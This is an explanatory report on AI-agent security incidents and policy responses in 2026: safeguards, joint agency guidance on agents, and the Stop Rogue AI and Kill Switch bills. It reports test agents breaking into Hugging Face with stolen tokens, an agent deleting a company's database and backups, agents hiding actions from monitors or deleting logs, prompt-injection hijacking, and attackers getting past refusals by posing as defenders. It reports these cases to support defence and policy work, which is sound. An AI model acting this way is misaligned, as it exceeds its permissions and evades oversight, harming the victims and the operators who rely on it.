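Few real figures compare the savings from a protective measure with its cost. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, with reducing potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024, but its report does not give the campaign's cost. IBM found that breaches cost almost $2 million less on average at companies that used AI and automation in their security work. It did not compare that difference with the price of the tools, and part of the difference may arise because companies that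 buy them are better run in other ways.

Companies may meanwhile be spending in response to what they hear about AI. In IBM's main survey, 64 per cent of organisations planned to increase security spending after a breach. IBM followed up in May 2026, and 456 of the same 602 organisations replied. Of these, 85 per cent planned to increase security spending after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. Both figures measure only planned spending, and the organisations that replied to the follow-up may have been more interested in the subject. The follow-up came before the summer's break-ins, so the headlines about rogue agents at Hugging Face cannot explain the result.

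## What each description leads defenders to do

Companies that plan to spend more on security still have to decide what to buy. Defenders who think of AI harm as misuse will try to keep strong models away from criminals and make likely victims harder to attack. Those who worry about autonomous misbehaviour will limit what agents can access and make sure people can stop them. Some safeguards help with both risks, and a defender with little money can start with those.

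### Keeping attackers out

A developer can check who its customers are, offer its strongest models only to those it has vetted, train the models to refuse harmful requests, and close the accounts of offenders. It can also tell other developers and the police how those offenders worked. Most of these measures depend on the attacker being a developer's customer, and a criminal who runs a downloaded model on his own computers has no account to close. Refusals also depend on the model correctly judging whether a request is harmful. The GTG-1002 spies got past refusals by posing as defenders. Hugging Face found that commercial models would not analyse an attack it was defending itself against.

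Potential victims therefore need safeguards that work whichever model the attacker has. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes a 30 November 2026 alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that use language models to automate parts of a break-in. CISA said it had dealt with numerous incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but gave no count. According to the alert, these programs use the same techniques and look for the same weaknesses as earlier attackers, but they work faster and against more targets.

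CISA accordingly recommends familiar measures: putting fewer machines on the internet, patching the riskiest flaws first, using logins that a fake website cannot steal, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that the NSA recommends much the same steps, plus an inventory of everything on the network.

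Because these programs are fast and cheap to run, small firms have more reason to worry. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled human attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because there were few such attackers, whereas an agent can also study a small firm's forgotten web pages and old software. Roth recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing every service, plug-in and long-lived password that nobody can justify keeping. His argument applies equally to an agent that nobody told to attack, because it too can find and use a forgotten service.

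None of this would stop most of the fraud behind the AI-related losses that the FBI reports. A finance clerk who receives a convincing call from a cloned voice needs a rule requiring her to call back on a known number before changing a supplier's bank details. The rule works equally well against a human impersonator, so the firm doesn't have to find out whether the voice was real.

### Keeping agents in

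Customer checks could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own models. It had also deliberately made them less likely to refuse. When the operator is legitimate and the task is innocent or authorised, the useful safeguards are limiting what the agent can reach, monitoring it, being able to stop it quickly, and checking that test environments are actually isolated.

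IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a smaller case that did not involve a hacking test. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which provides software to car businesses, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's entire live database and the backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. Better passwords would not have helped, because the agent already had valid access.

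Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official quoted by Johnson, said that companies can monitor agents, constrain their permissions and detect odd behaviour, but with some loss of capability and speed. For example, an agent that has to stop and ask for approval will finish fewer jobs overnight.

The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Against people who misuse AI | Against uninstructed actions |
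|---|---|---|
| Customer checks, restricted access, account bans | Keep known offenders off models that companies host | No use when a legitimate company runs the agent |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Hinders attackers who cannot disguise the request | Helps only if the model also stops when an innocent task leads to a harmful step |
| Shared threat intelligence | Helps others recognise the same attacker | Helps if it covers agents' behaviour and near-misses |
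| Faster patching | Closes known flaws | Closes the same flaws, but not those an agent discovers |
| Fraud controls | Stop payments to impostors | Can also stop an agent's unauthorised payment |
| Isolated testing | No effect on a criminal's own agent | Keeps tests away from real systems |
| Monitoring agents and being able to stop them | Useful if an attacker hijacks the firm's agent, but not if he runs his own | Can end the behaviour early |
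| Least privilege, short-lived credentials, protected logs | Limit the damage and preserve evidence | Limit the damage and preserve evidence |

### Three safeguards that serve both purposes

Least privilege works even when no one knows who gave the order, and it would have reduced the haulage firm's loss in all three versions of the leak.

A short-lived credential is a password or digital key that expires when a job ends. After that, neither a criminal who buys it nor an agent that finds it in an old file can use it. It helps much less against a fast intruder. John Harmon of the security company Elastic, quoted by MeriTalk, said that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. A key that lasts an hour gives such an attacker plenty of time, so a firm using short-lived credentials still has to limit what each one can access.

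Protected logs are stored on a separate system where neither an intruder nor an agent can alter them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) illustrates the need for them with a malicious employee who asks an agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has the necessary permissions, so it does both. An agent could also delete the logs uninstructed, to save disk space or to hide a shortcut from an automatic scorer, and investigators would lose the same evidence.

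Even perfect logs of an agent's commands may not show who was directing it. The same guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call the agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The logs record a trusted agent taking permitted actions, so to find the attacker, staff need to know what text the agent read before it acted as well as which commands it ran.

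### The May 2026 guidance for organisations that use agents

On 1 May, more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, CISA (2026) announced the Australian guidance together with the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six bodies wrote it for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and ordinary companies.

The agencies' central advice is that organisations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly". Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to prioritise containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. On that advice, the haulage firm should not have given its agent access to the personnel database. The agencies also suggest considering whether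 an agent is needed at all, since a company might do better to drop an unnecessary form than to automate it.

The assumption of unexpected behaviour applies whatever the cause. The guidance covers both manipulation by attackers and agents that find unintended shortcuts, such as one that is told to keep a server running and turns off security updates because they require a restart. The remedies for the two are largely the same. Agents should have credentials that expire when the job ends, should not be able to change their own permissions or write to their logs, and should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

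Human approval takes more of people's time than the other remedies. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports research by the security company BeyondTrust, which found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to some 132,000 user requests. At nearly ten commands per request, people who had to approve everything would soon approve without reading. The six bodies reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as deleting important records, and they want the system's designers or operators to decide which actions those are. If an agent could make that decision itself, it would be no safer than the one at PocketOS.

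The guidance uses the heading "Rogue agents" once, for agents that an attacker has compromised. CISA and the NSA endorsed that usage in May, but in October they helped write a definition that excludes such agents.

NIST's draft *Cyber AI Profile* of December 2025 may eventually help companies decide which of the many recommendations to follow first. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the profile covers securing a company's own AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI in one set of tables, and gives each item a priority from 1 to 3. A security manager using it would not have to choose between the two descriptions.

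### The ten practices of October 2026

The October guidance has a narrower audience. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and said it may also suit companies that use such agents. In a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA specifically mentioned unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". That description fits the agents in most of the summer's break-ins.

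The agencies arrange the ten practices in five stages.

**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Developers should build technical controls and prepare their staff. The agencies expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so developers can't rely on an open connection going unnoticed. They recommend listing the places an agent may connect to and blocking everything else, using each test machine only once, and restricting communication between agents to intended channels. OpenAI's shared package store did not meet this last recommendation. Instructions should also state the limits of the task, which the UK's AI Security Institute had left partly unwritten. The agencies also want drills, agreed measures of severity, outside auditors and a way for outsiders to report problems. Senior leaders should accept the risk before a training run or test begins.

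**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Developers should define where each agent may go and watch the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. Watching only the network would miss a plan that appears in an agent's reasoning text an hour before the agent connects to anything. The agencies also suggest "canaries", decoys placed outside the permitted area that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Under practice 4, agents should have no access to the monitors, and staff should allow for the possibility that an agent's output contains an attack on a monitor. This matters most when the monitor is a language model, since cleverly written text might mislead it.

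**Respond (practices 5 and 6).** According to National Law Review, investigators should keep the model, its environment and its logs, including a record of the actions that safeguards blocked. People should verify the important facts, and any model that helps should come from a different family than the one under investigation. Wijk and colleagues could not do this at OpenAI and had to use one of the two models involved in the attack. Meanwhile, the system should automatically stop the agents involved and pause similar ones, and staff should cancel any credentials the agents reached and remove hidden channels. The agencies also want a shutdown policy for when the monitor fails, so that an agent cannot gain time by disabling the monitor.

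**Recover (practice 7).** OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after removing the agents' credentials, and the agents had a new message board a day later. The agencies ask developers to do more than that. Developers should rebuild from verified versions, test every alarm and barrier, and check that the improved controls would have caught the original incident. They can do this by replaying a recording of the model's actions, which is useful because the model may not repeat its behaviour on demand. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect later. For example, a model that loses points whenever a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor.

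**Report (practices 8, 9 and 10).** Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties it only passed through, and give the affected parties' responders timelines and transcripts. They should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. Where appropriate, they should share details with the public as early as feasible. But in Manifold Security's ledger, described by IT Brew, the median delay between the first harmful action and disclosure was 70 days, and only 12 per cent of disclosures gave the exact model and version.

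Two further proposals would make such reports more useful. The opinion article in Eurasia Review calls for a common format that records what task the agent had, which boundary it crossed, what evidence exists, how people contained it and what followed. A developer in one country could then recognise a fault that a tester in another had already met. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says that if a tester discovers three months later that it set up an environment wrongly, the companies that pay for tests should be able to learn whether theirs ran there. The article also mentions an OpenAI model that broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests because the site's address matched a fictional name, so this fault affected yet another developer.

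### Whether the critics are right about the October guidance

Ariel Parnes, co-founder of Mitiga, complains in TechRadar that the guidance neglects the victims of agents. The text mostly supports him, since it contains no plan for a company that finds somebody else's agent in its network. It treats victims as people to notify and as a source of reports, which helps them only if the developer knows what its agents have done. Three days before OpenAI's security staff noticed anything, Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, so OpenAI could not have warned it.

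The complaint is weaker against official advice as a whole. NIST's general guidance on incident response applies to any victim, and in an alert on 30 November, three days before Parnes's article was published, CISA told organisations how to prepare for attacks by agents. CISA assumed a human attacker was behind them, but most of its advice would also be useful against an agent that had strayed outside a test.

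Parnes also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes prompt injection, which it does. The agencies don't explain this choice at length, but related plans make its purpose fairly clear. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop, quotes the White House's AI action plan, which called for AI to become part of existing incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST planned a separate document, alongside its updated general guidance, on capable agents that go beyond their tasks during training and testing. The October guidance matches that description. Its definition covers the failures that existing guidance handles worst, where there is no intruder to find and the developer has to examine its own model.

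The distinction also helps developers learn from reports. A developer that receives ten reports of uninstructed actions can look for a common fault in training. If prompt injections caused seven of the ten, it might retrain the model to solve a problem that came from how the agent read web pages.

An expert at BeyondTrust makes a more practical objection in the article that Lebanon24 summarises. He says investigators cannot yet apply the definition when an incident occurs, because they know the agent's identity, permissions and actions but not its intention. He is right about the timing, but the agencies do not require a classification before shutdown. They ask for shutdown policies that cover unintended activity and control failures in general. The danger is that a company will divide responsibility according to the definition. If only the AI safety team handles control incidents and only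 the security team handles attacks, the two teams may spend the first hours of an unexplained incident passing it back and forth.

The experts disagree most sharply about identity, meaning the accounts and keys through which agents act. Parnes considers this layer missing from the guidance, while the BeyondTrust expert calls it the strongest part, although the agencies rarely use the word. Both work for companies that sell security products, and BeyondTrust specialises in identity. The guidance partly supports both views. It recommends least privilege, managing credentials well and revoking any that an agent has reached, and ExecutiveGov notes that it cites a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting the digital tokens that prove who someone is. It gives much less detail on how a company would find every key its agents hold.

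The BeyondTrust article illustrates that gap with OpenCode, a company that told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had leaked. The leak affected 1.4 per cent of users, some of whom reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. OpenCode could not cancel the keys, because only the company that issued a key could do that, at the request of an account holder who might not have known about the leak.

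The May guidance is stronger here. It recommends giving each agent its own identity with unique keys, keeping a register of these identities, and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. A developer who read only the October document would miss this advice, so the criticism of that document is fair, though the May guidance mostly addresses it.

### A hospital's first hour

Suppose that one night a hospital's security analyst sees an account opening patient records far faster than a person could read them. The account belongs to the appointments software, and its credential is valid. The activity looks like the work of an AI agent, but not one she recognises. A criminal may have stolen the credential. Someone may have used planted text to hijack the hospital's own scheduling agent, or that agent may have hit a problem and found an unapproved way round it. The agent could even belong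 to a foreign company that thinks it is running a test.

She cannot tell which from the screen, and several things have to happen before anyone can:

1. Identify the credential, its owner and everything it can open, including outside services such as the laboratory that processes blood tests.
2. Ask the person with authority to contain an incident what the hospital can safely disconnect. The appointments system can probably go offline at night, but the system that records patients' medicines may not.
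3. Cancel the credential and end any session already using it, then ask outside companies to cancel the keys they issued.
4. Block the route by which data is leaving the hospital.
5. Copy the logs to a system the account cannot reach, and save the state of affected machines before anybody rebuilds them. If the hospital runs agents, keep the text they read and the commands they issued.
6. Search for the same pattern under other accounts, and for new accounts or keys that the agent may have created.
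7. Tell the doctors and nurses on duty what is unavailable, switch to paper where necessary, and check any records that the agent may have changed.

The order is approximate, and two people can do several of these steps at once. Some steps conflict. Cancelling the credential may destroy evidence that exists only while the session is open, but if patients' records are still leaking, stopping the loss comes first. Disconnecting one computer may not be enough. According to ExecutiveGov, participants at a NIST workshop warned that an agent can keep working through other tools and connected services, so staff have to revoke its permissions wherever they apply.

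Deciding what to disconnect is likely to be the slowest step. Roth points out that an alert takes seconds, while a decision to take a working system offline can take an hour. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises preparing for that decision by listing the accounts and keys that software uses, noting what the organisation can isolate without breaking its services, and estimating the damage from doing nothing. For a hospital, that damage includes harm to patients. A manager who hasn't worked out in advance whether the pharmacy can run without the network will either take too long to decide or guess.

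An hour would be quick by current standards. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey by the security company Trellix, in which 600 security chiefs estimated that they needed about seven hours to detect an incident involving a trusted account and eight more to respond. Trellix sells products for faster response, so it benefits from high estimates, but even if the true times are half as long, the agent would have finished long before anyone stopped it.

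By the next morning the cause begins to matter.

| What staff discover | Whom to contact about the cause | Should they expect extortion? | Who can stop the agent itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal ran the agent with a stolen credential | Police and the national cybersecurity agency | Yes | The criminal, or a company that hosts his agent or its model |
| Planted text hijacked the hospital's agent | The same, and the agent's supplier | Yes, if data has left | The hospital |
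| The hospital's agent acted uninstructed | The supplier and the model's developer | Only if somebody else has found the data | The hospital |
| Another organisation's agent acted uninstructed | That organisation, the model's developer and the national cybersecurity agency | Probably not | That organisation |

Patients whose records leaked need to know in every case, and the hospital may have a legal duty to tell them. What the hospital can tell them about the danger depends on who has the records. If a criminal has them, patients should watch for blackmail and fraud. If a developer's test agent copied them, the hospital can ask the developer to find and delete every copy, and to show from its logs where the copies went.

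The cause also determines whether blocking the account is enough. If the hospital blocks another company's agent, the agent may keep looking for a different way in until its task is finished, so someone has to find its operator. A criminal may also keep trying, but nobody can contact him to ask him to stop. If the hospital's own agent was responsible, staff can switch it off, but they should leave it off until they know whether to change what it reads or what it is allowed to do.

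Until someone identifies the operator, the hospital would do best to prepare for a criminal. Checking that the backups are safe takes a few hours and is worthwhile even if the incident turns out to be a test. If the hospital assumes a harmless test and waits for an apology, it could lose its backups as well. Staff can meanwhile ask the large AI developers whether one of their agents is involved, which takes almost no effort. They should not count on a developer coming forward unprompted, given the delays in Manifold's ledger.

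### What a defender loses by adopting only one description

A hospital that thinks only about misuse might do everything in CISA's November alert and still give its scheduling agent permission to delete records without asking. Its defences would be aimed at outside attackers. When the agent caused damage, staff would search for an intruder, reset passwords and perhaps restart the agent with the same permissions. They might also not tell the developer, who could have corrected the fault for other hospitals.

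A hospital that thinks only about rogue AI makes a different mistake. It might buy software to monitor its three agents and postpone patching an old server that is exposed to the internet. The criminals described in CISA's alert would break in through that server, and the monitoring software wouldn't detect their agents, which run on somebody else's machines. Nor would the software protect the finance office against a cloned voice.

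Hijacked agents can be left with no team responsible for them. The security team may regard them as an AI problem and the AI team as a security problem, since the agent malfunctioned only because an attacker wrote text that manipulated it. The May guidance avoids this by making agent security part of the ordinary security programme, run by the same people under the same access rules.

Trellix's survey suggests how much either description would leave out. At companies that had suffered incidents involving trusted accounts, AI and other autonomous systems caused 28 per cent of those incidents on average. Staff and other trusted users caused the rest, 29 per cent through deliberate abuse and 43 per cent through carelessness or accident.

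## How bills, laws and official wording adopt one description or the other

A newspaper can call an agent rogue without establishing who directed it, but a law's definitions determine which companies must report an incident, pay a penalty or shut down a model. Members of the US Congress used "rogue" freely in 2026 to promote their bills. Whether the word changed what those bills would do depends on the definitions and duties they contain.

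### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, put the term "rogue AI" in the title of a House bill. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) made the bill public on 3 September. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) dates its introduction to 9 September.

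The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. An organisation that followed them would keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems, verify who built and runs each one, monitor the agents in real time, keep tamper-proof logs, and be able to withdraw an agent's access at any time.

Gottheimer's office uses "rogue" in the announcement without defining it. The office is mainly worried that organisations don't know which agents they have, because employees switch some on and suppliers build others into their software. Security staff would call many of these agents shadow AI, which isn't covered by any of the definitions of rogue AI compared earlier. The Stop Rogue AI Act could therefore target an agent that is doing exactly what an employee asked.

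The standards would also cover hijacked agents, since the sponsors want monitoring that detects prompt injection, data theft and agents acting outside their approved limits. In the haulage firm's case, that covers both the planted web page and the payroll accident. The standards are less certain to cover the version with the stolen password, because the firm would already have listed and verified its own AI system. The inventory would look normal, and only monitoring for data theft might catch the export.

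Other kinds of misuse mostly fall outside the bill. A fraudster who clones a voice to fool a finance clerk never puts an agent on the firm's network. A criminal may also attack the firm with an agent running on his own computer. The sponsors describe an inventory of agents "operating on" an organisation's systems, while Infoblox, a company that supports the bill, describes finding agents "interacting with" them. Infoblox's wording would cover the criminal's agent and the sponsors' might not, so NIST would have to choose between them.

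In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer notes that nobody may drive without a number plate and insurance, and says the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". Some form of identification would have helped Hugging Face in July, but OpenAI's agents had used other people's login tokens, which is more like driving with stolen plates. The comparison also makes the bill sound stricter than it is, because plates are compulsory, while Axios reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations.

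Federal contractors and agencies would have less freedom. Axios writes that the bill would "push for" contractors bidding for new work to meet the standards, while Gottheimer's office says it requires contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. NIST already holds technical meetings and looks for gaps to produce voluntary guidelines for agents. The bill would mainly add a deadline and the government's buying power, so a haulage firm with no federal contracts would have no new duty.

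In the announcement, Daniel Kroese of the security company Palo Alto Networks praises the bill as the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", which may have been an earlier title. That title describes the contents better than the public one does, and using it would change none of the bill's duties. The word "rogue" helps win support for a bill about inventories and identity checks. Some of the bill's supporters would have commercial reasons to want those checks under any title. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, and Infoblox, whose business is the internet's domain name system, praises the bill for favouring standards built on that system.

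### The kill switch bill and its exception for tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down powerful AI systems. Their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says that an OpenAI model "recently went rogue" and that the bill addresses the problems this caused. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also uses "went rogue", without attributing the phrase to anyone.

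The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) does not use the word "rogue." It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at market prices. A company would come under it if it offered such systems to others and the systems brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would update these definitions every year.

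Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

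Any of four events would count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

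All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a structured test, so the exception, read literally, excludes the incident the bill's sponsors used to promote it. It also excludes the break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the deception of a software maintainer in the UK's tests.

OpenAI would have a good argument that the exception still applied after the agents got out, because the draft does not define "other structured testing" or require it to happen in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could reply that the test ended at that point, since the draft defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one.

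The mismatch may have arisen because the draft is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and three days before Hugging Face told anyone about it. The drafters were presumably thinking of tests that stay inside the laboratory. The exception makes sense for those tests, because developers provoke bad behaviour to study it, and a duty to report every instance would discourage them from looking. The exception could keep that benefit if it ended as soon as a model affected anything outside the test.

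According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, Lieu and nine other House members later wrote to their leaders, on 15 September, that Congress could not rely on "what are clearly risky testing protocols" or on the incidents that companies chose to report. Unless its definition changes, Lieu's own bill would do little about either problem.

### Goals, means and criminals in the same bill

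Another difficulty with the loss-of-control clause is that it depends on whether the system pursued an unintended goal, but in most of the 2026 incidents the system pursued an intended goal by unintended means. OpenAI's agents, for example, were trying to pass their test.

The drafters partly dealt with this by listing examples. A loss-of-control scenario includes a system that behaves contrary to instructions in connection with critical infrastructure or "another high-stakes context", changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitor, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These examples all describe means, so a court would still have to decide whether each is enough by itself or must also involve an unintended goal.

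The severity requirements are also uneven. The clause on concealment sets no minimum harm, so an agent that hid a trivial shortcut from a monitor could trigger the duty to report, while one that openly did $90 million of damage might not, unless its conduct also counted as loss of control.

A hijacked agent would fit the loss-of-control definition well, because neither the developer nor the operator intended the attacker's goal. CISA would therefore administer a law under which a prompt injection could count as a loss of control, although the same event is not a control incident under the October guidance it helped write.

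Parts of the bill also cover misuse. A company would have to be able to suspend any account that posed a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, as the GTG-1002 spies' accounts did. The clause on deaths and damage may also cover misuse, because it requires only that "a developer or operator" did not intend the conduct. If criminals used a hosted model to do $200 million of damage to hospitals, the attack might qualify because the developer did not intend it, even though the criminals did.

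The sponsors had a misuse case in mind from the start. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and exploit security flaws. Roll Call reports that the controls covered only foreign nationals, but that Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and so suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu's office complains that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law". Still, officials had used an existing law to take two leading models away from the public because people might misuse them, and had done so without calling anything rogue.

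The bill would do little about criminals who download a model, because no company can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. An article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reports his view that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can modify and run on their own equipment.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has been lobbying for a bill that covers both misuse and loss of control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on reporting by Politico, the government could block the release of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, cyberattacks that use AI, or a laboratory losing control of its model or agents.

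Under this structure, it matters much less who directed the harm. An evaluator who feared that a model could bring down a country's hospitals would not have to predict whether a criminal would order the attack or the model would start it without instructions. The evaluator would still have to show that the danger was large enough. The article's headline makes this sound harder than it is because it mentions 50 deaths but leaves out injuries.

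The evaluators would be independent organisations registered with the Commerce Department. A laboratory could pay them if the payment did not affect their independence. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department, which would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington. The judge would decide whether to halt the release.

No other federal department or official could order a laboratory to stop releasing a model. That could conflict with Lieu's bill, which lets Homeland Security act first and go before a judge afterwards. Whether it does may depend on whether shutting down a model already in use counts as stopping its release. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. Anthropic also has an interest in dealing with one department that must persuade a judge, because it lost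 access to two of its own products in June without a court hearing.

The financial thresholds in both proposals are far above the cost of an ordinary breach. At IBM's average of $4.99 million per breach, about 20 breaches would reach the $100 million in Lieu's bill and about 200 would reach Anthropic's $1 billion. Whether an incident met either threshold would depend largely on whether officials added victims' losses together. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, and even if each lost only a fifth of IBM's average, the total would be about $100 million. If officials counted each break-in separately, probably none would come close to either threshold.

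### One break-in under five texts

Suppose a large developer's agent is doing an ordinary job for a customer and breaks into another company's network without being told to. It copies some files and hides nothing from its monitors. The break-in does $5 million of damage, but nobody is hurt. The table shows how five texts apply to this break-in and to the same break-in during a hacking test. Stix and colleagues compared the European phrase with other definitions of loss of control.

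| Text | Words that matter | During ordinary work | During a test | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Agents "behaving outside their approved limits" | Covered by the monitoring standards | Probably the same | Bill; voluntary except for federal agencies and contractors |
| AI Kill Switch Act | "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" | Only if it counts as loss of control, for instance in a "high-stakes context" | Excluded on a literal reading | Bill; binding if enacted |
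| Anthropic's draft | Risk of $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or injured | No, unless it reveals a much larger danger | The same, and the test could provide the evidence | Draft; binding if enacted |
| EU code of practice | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Arguably, because the operator could not reliably direct it | Arguably; the phrase makes no exception for tests | Code of practice |
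| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits | Yes, if significant | Yes, if significant | Voluntary |

The company's duties differ from row to row, even though the harm is the same. The two proposals that could force a developer to stop are also the least likely to cover a break-in of this size. The October guidance fits it best, but developers don't have to follow it.

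Whether an incident qualifies under Lieu's bill could also depend on the victim's industry. A break-in at a power company would probably qualify because it would involve critical infrastructure, while the same commands on a furniture maker's network might not. If the victim sued in California, the developer could not argue in its defense that the agent had acted autonomously, regardless of the victim's industry or whether a test was under way.

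### Where the bills stood in Congress

The word "rogue" also appeared in appeals for other legislation. Solender reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. The ten House members used the phrase "warning shots" instead. Axios reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, has proposed that the Federal Trade Commission set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

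Despite the urgency, Congress did not vote quickly. In mid-September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess ending after the November elections, and he warned against smothering innovation. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax and argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. On 21 September, Gottheimer was still urging Congress to "get back to work".

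At that point the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act had been introduced but had not become law. Anthropic's proposal was still a draft for which the company was seeking support. So far members of Congress have used "rogue" to help explain why they want a law, but these examples don't show that the term has won them any votes.

### From artificial to super intelligence

On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). MeriTalk reports that it directs executive branch agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their communications, websites, reports and policy documents.

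A week before signing the order, Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". On the day he signed it, he said, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." According to a White House fact sheet, the new name conveys what today's systems can do, whereas the old one implies that they only imitate or automate human intelligence.

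The order defines SI as the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence. It does not change the wording of statutes, and agencies do not have to revise earlier regulations, contracts or grants. By itself, the order changes only the label, so a company with a federal contract for an AI system has the same obligations as before, even if the agency's next letter calls the system SI.

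The label is still likely to confuse people, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than humans. One supporter of Lieu's bill used it that way in July when he warned of "human extinction posed by superintelligent AI". In the government's new sense, the word also covers the software behind America.gov, a website where people can ask about federal services in plain language. Someone who reads "SI control incident" in the October guidance might expect a machine that has outwitted humanity, but the guidance would also apply to a much less capable agent that switched off its monitoring software.

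Federal records will contain both names for years because agencies don't have to revise old documents. Researchers who search only for "AI" will miss some reports written after September 2026, and those who search only for "SI" will miss nearly all earlier ones. Official mentions of AI risk would appear to fall that autumn even if officials were no less worried.

The order could eventually affect the law. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to submit wording for a federal definition of SI and to assess whether that definition should modify or replace the legal definition of AI. Lieu's bill uses the existing legal definition. If Congress adopted a narrower one, the bill and any law that relied on the definition could cover fewer systems.

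Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops AI superintelligence. The White House's definition of super intelligence also covers the software that answers questions about passports on America.gov, which Sanders presumably does not mean to include. His bill would need its own definition to make clear which developers it covers.
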